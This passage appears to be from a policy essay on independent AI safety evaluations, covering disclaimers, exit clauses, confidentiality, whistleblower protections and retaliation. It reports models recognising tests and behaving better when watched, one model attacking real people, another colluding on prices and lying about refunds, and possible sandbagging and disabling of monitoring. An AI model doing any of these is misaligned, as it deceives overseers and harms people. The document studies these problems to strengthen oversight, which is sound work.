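If the project lead refuses, the evaluator goes to the board or its safety committee. Directors may not know about the restriction, and they have less reason than the project lead to protect a launch date. Companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to have a board committee oversee their controls. At a hospital, the right person might be the executive responsible for patient safety. The contract should say whom to contact, because a project lead is unlikely to introduce the evaluator to that person during a dispute.

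If that fails too, the evaluator can give a qualified conclusion if the gap affects only part of what it was asked to judge. If the gap undermines the whole conclusion, it can issue a disclaimer, provided the client lets readers see the reason. It should withdraw if the client insists on hiding the restriction, or if the client's conduct has made the evaluator doubt the evidence it already has.

| What the client does | What to find out | Remedy to request | If the client refuses |
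|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the model | What changed, and whether earlier results still hold | A repeat of key tests on the version it will release | Name the version tested and claim nothing about the released one |
| Brings the release forward | Which tests no longer fit | The original date, or more computing power and staff | List the unfinished tests and drop the conclusions that need them |
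| Withholds promised data | Whether the obstacle is the client's choice or, for example, a privacy law | A partly redacted copy, or a chance to read the data on site | Qualify the conclusions that depend on it, or disclaim if they all do |
| Tells staff not to talk | Whether the order covers everyone or one subject | Written permission for staff to speak freely | Say whom it asked to meet and whom it met |
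| Presses for softer wording | Whether it disputes a fact or dislikes the tone | Written corrections with evidence | Keep the wording, or withdraw if the client can impose its own |

If the model version changes during an engagement, earlier results may not hold for the new version. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and found that some did better on biological and chemical tasks and others on hacking or autonomous work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version and later confirmed that its findings seemed representative of the final model. Other evaluators should ask for time to make the same check.

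Some requests to change wording are acceptable. Jurkovic and colleagues state at the top of their October 2026 review that METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusion. Readers learn from that statement that the two sides discussed the text and roughly how far the changes went, though they can't judge each edit.

### Restrictions by the client and limits of the science

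Evidence may be missing because the client has not provided it or because nobody knows how to get it. To tell which, an evaluator can ask what would fill the gap and whether the client could supply it. The client is responsible if the missing evidence is a set of records on its servers. If filling the gap would take a test that nobody has invented, the client has done nothing wrong, though the evaluator may still have to issue a disclaimer.

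METR's measurements of AI capabilities show how this happens. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the test was nearly too easy for the model. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only guessed how long a person would need. Anthropic could not have narrowed the interval much by granting more access, because METR needed harder tasks.

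In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's updated test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to read and score a research proposal, so an evaluator on a short contract will get fewer results and argue more about what they mean.

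An evaluator can also limit its own testing. After its agents attacked real people during a hacking exercise in July, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A client whose evaluation fell in that period would have lost some tests through no fault of its own.

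The report should say why the evaluator could not answer a question. "We were unable to test for deception" could mean that the client refused access, that no reliable test exists or that the evaluator ran out of staff. Clearer wording would be "The client gave us everything we asked for, but no available test can settle this question", or "The client declined to share the transcripts we needed." If both problems occurred, the report should include both, because otherwise the client can excuse its refusal by pointing out, correctly, that the science is immature.

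### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

The best-known disclaimer in AI evaluation involved both kinds of limit. In January 2026, Apollo Research began testing Opus 4.6 for signs of misalignment. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. The system card was public by 6 February, at most 13 days after Apollo first had access to the model.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it might be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the system card, Apollo said that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

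Apollo looked for bad behaviour and found nothing serious, but that result was weak evidence that the model was sound. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model would seriously misbehave if it detected no monitoring at 10 per cent. If the tests would expose such a model 80 per cent of the time, and a sound model always passes, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. But if the bad model recognises the tests 95 per cent of the time and then behaves perfectly, the tests will expose it only 4 per cent of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.6 per cent.

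Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people during UK AISI's hacking exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

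The same rule applies to another outside test of Opus 4.6. Andon Labs had the model run a simulated vending business, where it colluded with competitors on prices and lied to customers about refunds. Its instructions to do what it took to maximise profit may explain some of this, but the findings were still worth reporting. If Apollo had seen something comparable, evaluation awareness would not have been a good reason to withhold it.

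UK AISI tested the same model over three working days and did publish findings. It asked a narrower question, whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research when a company used it internally, and found no instances of sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier Claude models. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, more often than either earlier model. An evaluator therefore could not assume that the model had failed to recognise a test just because it didn't mention one.

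UK AISI handled this with a good paragraph on limitations, which other evaluators could adapt. It warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident nobody would catch it. The model might also behave differently in a real setting, and the tests covered few scenarios and only one kind of risk. These caveats were enough because UK AISI reported only that no sabotage occurred "on our task suite". Apollo was assessing alignment more generally, so the same caveats would have undermined almost all of a favourable verdict.

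Anthropic's share of the responsibility is less clear. It controlled the release date, and Apollo thought more experiments might have produced useful evidence, so time was part of the problem. But the statement does not say that Apollo asked for an extension or that Anthropic refused one. Anthropic also acknowledged that the tests were inconclusive and said it still wanted to work with Apollo. An evaluator in the same position should record how long the missing experiments would take and whether it asked for that time. Readers could then tell whether the timetable or the state of the science was the bigger obstacle.

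*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic treated Apollo's lack of a result as a "Non-Event". That is an unfair description of the system card, which gives the episode its own section and includes a statement that Apollo endorsed. But the complaint is right about the consequences, because Anthropic released the model without the assessment.

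### Evaluation awareness since February

Evaluators now face this problem much more often. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 because the tests and measures differ.

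A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would in real use, so an evaluator also needs to know how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount a good score.

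One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that gave models an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

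An outside evaluator could repeat this check early in an engagement. If behaviour improves when the model is told about the test, the evaluator should not rely on clean results from tests that the model may have recognised. If behaviour stays the same, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

Awareness can also affect tests of what a model can do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations that don't test their behaviour. A model that deliberately fails a hacking task looks safer than it is. METR uses automated monitors to catch this, but an evaluator without such monitors or access to the model's reasoning should be slow to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

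An evaluator that disclaims its results for this reason could write: "The model behaved well in our tests but often recognised that it was being tested. We don't know how it would behave when it doesn't recognise a test, and nobody should cite these results as evidence that it is safe."

### When 40 of 100 tests disappear

Whether missing tests require a disclaimer depends a lot on how they went missing. Suppose a bank wants to claim publicly that its customer service agent would exceed its permissions in no more than five of an evaluator's 100 test scenarios. Forty scenarios involve payments, and the other 60 involve account questions and complaints. Partway through, 40 of the 100 tests are lost. The evaluator runs the remaining 60 and finds no violations.

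If a server fault removed the 40 tests at random, the bank can still make its claim. For the claim to be false, at least six scenarios would have to produce violations, and the fault would have to have removed every one of them. The chance of losing six particular scenarios is

40/100 × 39/99 × 38/98 × 37/97 × 36/96 × 35/95 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3 per cent. The lost tests would matter more if the bank had wanted to claim that there were no violations at all, since a single bad scenario would have had a 40 per cent chance of disappearing. They also weaken any claim about customers' requests in general, because the trial-count rule gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent from 60 clean tests, compared with 3 per cent from 100.

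A fault partway through testing removes a random set of tests only if the tests were in random order. If the evaluator started with the easy scenarios, a fault in the second week would remove the hard ones. The evaluator should therefore shuffle the tests before it begins.

The calculation is useless if the bank chose which tests to cancel. The bank may have picked the 40 that its engineers expected the agent to fail, in which case the true number of violations could be anything from none to 40. Even without proof that the bank did this, the evaluator can't treat 60 tests selected by an interested party as representative of the full 100.

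The evaluator can still give a qualified conclusion if the bank cancelled a clearly defined group of scenarios. If it cancelled every payment scenario and nothing else, for example, the results for the other subjects are complete. The evaluator should first check that the bank had not seen any interim results before cancelling, and that customers will not mainly use the agent for payments. If payments will be their main use, the gap is pervasive and the evaluator should disclaim a conclusion.

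| Conclusion | Wording | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | "The agent would exceed its permissions in no more than five of our 100 scenarios. We ran 60, with no violations. A server fault removed the other 40 at random." | The evaluator had shuffled the tests and can confirm the fault |
| Qualified | "Except for payments, where the bank cancelled all 40 of our tests, the agent stayed within its permissions in every scenario." | The bank removed one whole subject, had seen no results, and payments are a minor use |
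| Disclaimer | "We reach no conclusion on whether the agent stays within its permissions. The bank chose 40 of our 100 tests and cancelled them, and any of these could have revealed a violation." | The bank picked tests from several subjects, or removed the subject that matters most |

An evaluator that disclaims can put the 60 results in an appendix, but not in the summary, where the bank could quote "60 out of 60". Bad results don't need this caution, because six violations in the 60 tests would make the bank's claim false whatever the other 40 showed. The evaluator should then report that the claim is false, even if the bank chose every test that remained.

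### What a report should disclose about its conditions

Readers can apply this reasoning only if the report describes the conditions of the work. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for this, either as a separate document or as part of the main report. An audit card covers six subjects:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
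- what they evaluated, and for what purpose;
- how they did it;
- their access to the system, time, computing power and funding;
- how the evaluators were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

Evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also say what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the system. This would help readers when a client replaces the model soon after the evaluator leaves.

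Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how fully they covered each subject, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). Coverage was fairly good for what was evaluated (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but averaged only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the client chose and paid the evaluators. Thirteen reports had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection or payment.

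Many of these reports came from developers testing their own models, and those developers may see less need to describe their access. But seven came from outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo and UK AISI. Four of those seven scored zero on access, and all seven scored zero on selection and payment. Outside evaluators have since improved, at least on access, as the opening statements of METR's autumn reports on Anthropic show.

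An evaluation with a complete audit card can still be poor. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes the work, so a report that admits there was no outside review, and justifies this, can get full marks on that subject. A card that describes only the final arrangements could also hide a dispute. An evaluator that was promised 100 tests but ran 60 might accurately report that it "ran 60 tests", and readers wouldn't know about the other 40.

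The evaluator should therefore use its log to publish what the client promised in the contract alongside what it delivered. For the bank, that could take three sentences: "Our contract provided for 100 tests over 20 days. On day 9 the bank cancelled 40 of them without giving a reason. We asked the project lead to restore them by day 11 and the board's risk committee to restore them by day 13, but neither did."

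## Leaving an engagement and what to say afterwards

If neither the project lead nor the board restores what was agreed in the contract, the evaluator may have to leave. How much it can say afterwards depends on clauses that both sides accepted before the dispute began.

### How a silent exit misleads

Suppose a developer announces in January that an evaluator will spend eight weeks testing whether the developer's monitoring catches misbehaving AI agents. In week three the developer withdraws access to the monitoring records and the evaluator leaves, but its contract requires it to keep the departure confidential. In April the developer releases the model and says it "worked with outside experts on our monitoring before release". The statement is true, but customers who remember the January announcement and hear no complaint from the evaluator assume that eight weeks of testing went well.

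The developer could get much the same benefit by saying nothing in April and leaving the January announcement online. Readers would have been better off if the evaluator had refused the job, because there would have been no announcement to remember.

Form 8-K prevents this when an auditor leaves a listed American company, but an AI evaluator has only its contract.

### Exit clauses to secure before signing

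| Clause | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Triggers | "We may leave if you withdraw promised access and don't restore it within five working days, try to change our conclusions, misdescribe our work in public, or punish anyone for talking to us." |
| Notice | "We will give you five working days' written notice and tell you what would persuade us to stay. We may leave at once if we can no longer trust the evidence you give us." |
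| Payment | "You will pay for each day we worked and for costs we can't cancel, whatever we found." |
| Data | "We will return or delete your confidential material within 20 working days. We will keep our own notes, our log of restrictions and our letters to each other." |
| End of confidentiality | "Our duty of confidentiality ends two years after we leave, except for trade secrets that you have listed in writing." |
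| Announcement | "Either of us may announce that the work ended early, when it ended and who ended it." |
| Reasons | "We may explain why we left, as long as we don't reveal the listed secrets." |
| Completed results | "We may publish the results of any test we finished, under the same redaction rules as a full report." |

A contract that lists the specific events that allow an evaluator to leave is better than one that gives a general right to leave after a "material breach", because lawyers can argue for months about what is material. The evaluator should still keep a right to leave for any other reason on longer notice, since nobody can foresee every problem.

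These clauses should also apply when the client ends the work. Otherwise, a client that receives a resignation notice could dismiss the evaluator the next day and treat the dismissal as a confidential business decision.

The payment clause affects the evaluator's judgement. If the fee is $200,000 for 40 days of work and the evaluator leaves after 25, a contract that pays by the day entitles it to $125,000. If the contract pays only on delivery of a final report, the evaluator loses that $125,000 by leaving, which gives it a financial reason to stay and sign a report.

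The client is entitled to get its confidential material back, but an evaluator that destroys all its records can't defend itself if the client later disputes its account of the engagement. If the client objects to the evaluator keeping its notes, a lawyer or another neutral custodian can hold a sealed copy.

The two sides may also disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. An arbitrator can settle any dispute over money later, but the announcement shouldn't have to wait for that, because the client may release the model in the meantime.

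Clients have a fair objection to all this, which is that an evaluator could threaten a damaging announcement to win a petty quarrel. The notice period gives the client a chance to fix the problem or prepare a reply. The evaluator can also limit the damage by stating what its departure does not show, which EY's letter to Super Micro did badly. For the January example, the statement might be:

"On 14 March we stopped evaluating the company's monitoring, five weeks early. The company had promised us its monitoring records but withdrew them on 4 March. We finished 60 tests of the model and are publishing the results. We could not check whether the monitoring works, so we reach no conclusion about it."

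An evaluator that can negotiate only the right to announce its departure can still prevent the worst misunderstanding by stating, "We ended our evaluation on 14 March before completing it. Nobody should cite our work as evidence that the model is safe."

The terms that companies and evaluators have published so far cover disagreements more fully than departures. The protocols in OpenAI's November announcement have six headings, including dispute resolution and publication, none of which concerns an early exit. Transluce explains how it can escalate a disagreement, but not how it could leave or what it could announce afterwards. The contracts may be more detailed.

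### What confidentiality should never cover

Some information should reach certain people whatever the contract protects, and whether or not the evaluator has left.

An evaluator's right to go to the client's board matters because directors can't act on a danger that managers hide from them. Transluce has a good version of this right with OpenAI. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings.

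Transluce needs this route because it has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that one of those models was deceiving its overseers, the committee would learn about it but the public would not.

Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, which lets an evaluator answer a subpoena but not warn a regulator unprompted. The agreement should therefore also allow the evaluator to report concerns to regulators voluntarily and answer their follow-up questions, since a regulator will rarely act on a single letter.

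**Imminent serious danger.** Suppose an evaluator testing a hospital's referral software discovers that it drops patients who describe chest pain in a certain way. The evaluator should tell the hospital within hours. If the hospital doesn't switch the software off or start checking referrals by hand, the evaluator should be free to tell the health regulator, and to warn other hospitals that use the same product if the regulator can't act in time. The evaluator needs to disclose only enough for people to protect themselves.

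Companies may worry that an evaluator with alarming views about AI will find imminent danger everywhere. The contract can define imminent danger as a specific and credible risk of death, serious injury or comparable large-scale harm before the ordinary publication process would end. A general belief that the company is moving too fast would not qualify. The contract can also require two senior people at the evaluator to approve the disclosure.

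Evaluators should also refuse non-disparagement clauses, which can forbid criticism even when it is true and uses only public information. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept such clauses or risk losing vested shares. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

### Whether whistleblower law protects contractors

An evaluator without these clauses can't rely on California law to protect staff who speak up. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A METR researcher working in Anthropic's office does that kind of work but is METR's employee, so the law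 doesn't appear to cover them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have included contractors, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

US federal law reaches further, but on narrower subjects. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. The Act covers reports of fraud and securities violations, so it might help someone who discovers that a listed AI company has lied to investors about safety, but it would not help someone whose client had told investors the truth about a dangerous model. SEC rules also forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation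 of law.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive suits evaluators much better. It covers self-employed people and staff who work under contractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through work, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself. However, the directive protects only reports about breaches of particular EU laws, and it protects people who go straight to the public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public.

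None of these laws gives a general right to disclose that a client obstructed an evaluation. An evaluator that wants to explain an ordinary dispute over access still needs the exit clause.

### How a client can retaliate

A client can punish an evaluator without breaking any of these laws, most easily by paying late. A small nonprofit may run short of money before it can force the client to pay, so it should ask for payment in advance or in monthly instalments.

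Lawsuits are rarer but much more frightening. In 2023 X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group published research on hate speech on the platform. X claimed tens of millions of dollars in damages, partly for breach of contract. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 and wrote that the case was about punishing the group for its speech. The group won in that court, but it had to defend itself for eight months, and a client with a signed confidentiality agreement would have a more plausible claim than X did. An evaluator can ask for a cap on its liability and for a promise that the client will pay the evaluator's legal costs if the client sues and loses.

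Future access is the hardest thing to protect. A contract can guarantee access until the current engagement ends, but no client will promise to keep hiring a critic indefinitely. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. It cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, though a senior Commission official replied that the settlement did not require it to do so. A company that stops inviting an evaluator back doesn't have to give any reason.

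### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Retaliation can also affect the employees who help an evaluator. Three former OpenAI employees say this happened in autumn 2026, but OpenAI disputes it.

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said its investigation had confirmed violations of its policies and uncovered a pattern of misconduct. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

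A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies on the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and they say he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

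Wang's case seems to have little to do with METR. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and the letter says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the dismissals "pretextual".

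OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. But it told NPR, in the broadcaster's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

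Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, perhaps with good reason, since the details could be confidential. The three have given a detailed account, but only of the allegations they know about. A company can also dismiss someone for a real breach that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee.

The effect on other employees is easier to judge. METR's main contact lost his job and says it was for how he talked to METR. Anyone who reads that has a reason to tell the next evaluator less, even if OpenAI's decision was entirely justified. The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help both sides. It also expresses a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded assessors in November.

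To protect its contacts, an evaluator can ask the client before the work starts for a written list of who may share what, and a quick way to get permission for anything else. When a contact offers something unexpected, the evaluator can ask whether they are authorised to share it and note the answer. Those notes could later support an employee whom the client accuses of saying too much. The contract should also let the evaluator confirm publicly that a contact stayed within the agreed rules, if it believes they did.

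### Proposed safe harbours

A legal safe harbour would protect evaluators from some of these threats without a separate negotiation each time. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also proposed a technical safe harbour, under which companies would commit not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research, perhaps with a trusted third party such as a university vouching for the researchers.

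The proposal mainly helps people who test public models without a contract, such as an academic whose account a company might close for trying to break its safeguards. It helps embedded evaluators less, since their main worry is a confidentiality agreement they signed. The commitments would also be voluntary, so a company could write the rules narrowly or withdraw them after an embarrassing report.

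The US Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But companies can still sue, and much AI evaluation is not security research. For example, showing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice doesn't necessarily reveal a security flaw.

A safe harbour for contracted evaluators would have to override contracts. A short statute could make a confidentiality clause unenforceable against a report to a regulator, a warning of imminent serious danger, or a plain statement that an evaluation ended early. It could also extend SB 53's protections to contractors and their staff. Companies would reasonably want it to exclude people who publish trade secrets for money or spite, so evaluators would still have to show that they disclosed no more than necessary. Such a statute would be a better use of legislators' time than trying to protect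 all good-faith research at once, because it would cover the few disclosures that matter most and keep ordinary secrets protected.

### Social Science One's deadline for Facebook

Researchers who depended on a technology company's data have had to decide whether to leave in the past. In 2018 the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook data about elections and democracy. Above all, researchers were promised a large dataset on the web links that people shared on Facebook, with information about who saw and clicked on them. Eight charitable funders paid for the research, so Facebook did not control the grants.

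By August 2019 the programme had selected 83 scholars, but Facebook had delivered only part of the data. According to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), the funders wrote that this had made some of the approved research difficult and some impossible. They recommended winding down the project if Facebook did not deliver the promised data by 30 September. The Social Science Research Council, which ran the grants, immediately stopped reviewing proposals and promised to pay current researchers in full whatever Facebook did.

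The funders wrote that sharing the data was technically and legally harder than any of the parties had understood, and they did not accuse Facebook of bad faith. Their explanation was plausible, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited millions of users' data, had begun with data that an academic collected.

Facebook missed the deadline, which meant winding the project down under the funders' terms. Social Science One itself kept working with Facebook, and in February 2020 they released a dataset covering about 38 million links, with random noise added to protect users' privacy.

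The data had a serious error. Facebook had left out users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users, and did not tell researchers until September 2021. By then, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), researchers had used the data in numerous studies. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the dataset did not match a report Facebook published that summer.

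Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. They found that the faulty data had overstated the share of clicks that went to fake news, so the error did not make Facebook look good. Their main results changed little, but other studies may have been affected more, especially if they compared political users with everybody else.

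The funders handled their exit well. They specified the missing data, set a deadline, announced publicly what would happen if Facebook missed it, and protected the researchers from being penalized for Facebook's failure. But the funders could leave much more easily than the scholars, some of whom had planned years of work around the data. An AI evaluator can also walk out, but its staff may have turned down other work to do the job. It should therefore agree on payment for an early exit before it sets any ultimatum.

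Giglietto found the missing users because he could compare the data with a separate source. Neither leaving nor staying would have exposed them, so an evaluator should ask for some independent way to check what a client supplies. It needs one more promise from the client that outlasts the engagement: "If you learn that data you gave us was wrong, you will tell us within ten working days, even after we have left, and we may correct our published results."

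### Leaving or staying with a disclaimer

Leaving sends a stronger signal than staying and issuing a disclaimer, but it ends the evaluator's access to evidence. The evaluator should leave if the client uses the evaluator's presence as reassurance, even if readers can see the disclaimer and the remaining evidence is sound. Otherwise, the evaluator should stay as long as it can still learn something useful.

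Apollo Research may soon have to decide whether to leave its engagement with OpenAI. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions during the talks. The safety group Nightingale considers the access too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's agreement (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The talks were continuing on 5 December.

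Both statements could be partly true if OpenAI meant to widen the access later and Apollo had no firm date for it. A written schedule would settle that. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo's agreement still allows it to report on the part of training it has seen and list the questions it could not assess. Staying on those terms would be reasonable unless OpenAI cites the pilot as evidence about how its models behave in internal use. Apollo considers its right to explain its conditions essential to the pilot, and the dispute is a good argument for that right. If the contract had kept the conditions secret, outsiders might have gone on assuming for four months that Apollo had all the access OpenAI announced in November.

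An evaluator that knows of a danger should report it before turning to its own dispute with the client. Suppose it has discovered that agents can switch off the client's monitoring, and the client then cuts its access. If the evaluator resigns over the access and mentions nothing else, its statement will be true, but the people at risk still won't know about the flaw. It should report the flaw in writing to someone who can fix it, get confirmation that they received the report, and go to the board or a regulator if nothing happens. It doesn't have to stay while it does this, but if it is the only outsider able to check the repair, and the client will let it, staying a few more days may be worth the discomfort.

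A lack of public withdrawals is weak evidence that evaluators are generally satisfied, because no general law requires AI companies or evaluators to announce a withdrawal, and a contract may forbid it. Suppose evaluators have walked out of ten engagements and each departure had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each departure had a 50 per cent chance instead, that figure would be about 0.1 per cent. The lack of public withdrawals would be informative only if most contracts let evaluators announce that they had left.

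## Whether refusing helps when another evaluator will accept

Refusing a bad contract may do no good, because the client may hire a less demanding evaluator. The first evaluator then learns nothing about the system, and the public gets a worse report or none. But if every evaluator accepts bad contracts for this reason, clients have no reason to improve their terms.

### What a refusal has to achieve

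An example with made-up numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a report produced under good terms is worth 10 to the people who rely on it, and one produced under weak terms is worth 4. If the evaluator refuses the weak terms and the client won't improve them, the outcome is worth 1, because readers still have the client's own account and perhaps a thin report from another evaluator.

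Let *p* be the chance that the client concedes after a refusal. Accepting the weak terms gives 4. Refusing gives, on average,

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*,

which is more than 4 if *p* is above one third. For any other values, with *G* for the good report, *W* for the weak one and *F* for a failed refusal, the threshold is (*W* − *F*)/(*G* − *F*).

A client is less likely to concede if another evaluator will accept its terms. Suppose it would concede half the time if it couldn't find a replacement, and never if it could. Four other evaluators could do the work, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of accepting the weak terms. The client will then find at least one replacement about 76 per cent of the time, so *p*, the chance that refusing wins a concession, is about 12 per cent. On these numbers the evaluator should take the weak contract.

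The replacement evaluator's quality matters too. If its report would be as good as the first evaluator's weak one, a failed refusal is worth 4 instead of 1, and the public loses nothing. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a reason to accept only if someone else would do it worse. If the replacement's report would mislead people and be worth −2, the threshold for refusing rises from one third to one half.

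The answer changes if the evaluator's own weak report would create false assurance. Suppose the report is worth −2 because the contract hides its restrictions. Refusing is then better even if the client will never concede, as long as a failed refusal is still worth 1. An evaluator might reply that a replacement would write something even more misleading, worth −5, in which case refusing is better only if *p*, the chance that the client concedes, is above 20 per cent. That argument is suspect because it would justify almost any contract as long as somebody worse was available. It also leaves out the evaluator's reputation, which makes a misleading report more persuasive. The evaluator would do better to press for the right to describe the restrictions, which could make the report merely limited instead of misleading.

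Repeated dealings can justify a refusal that will probably fail. If *p* is 20 per cent, refusing gives 2.8 on average, 1.2 less than accepting. But suppose the evaluator expects five more contracts with this client and would otherwise do each on weak terms. Good terms would add 6 to the value of each contract, so refusing now is better overall if it raises the chance of good terms on each one by more than 4 percentage points. The client might also stop inviting the evaluator, which would reduce the value of each contract by 3. A 10 per cent risk of that raises the required increase to 9 points.

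Refusing is more worthwhile if the evaluator keeps the right to mention it. Readers who learn that an experienced evaluator turned the job down over a publication veto can discount any later report. If that makes a failed refusal worth 3, the threshold falls from 33 per cent to 14 per cent. The evaluator should therefore be wary of any confidentiality agreement that covers the negotiations.

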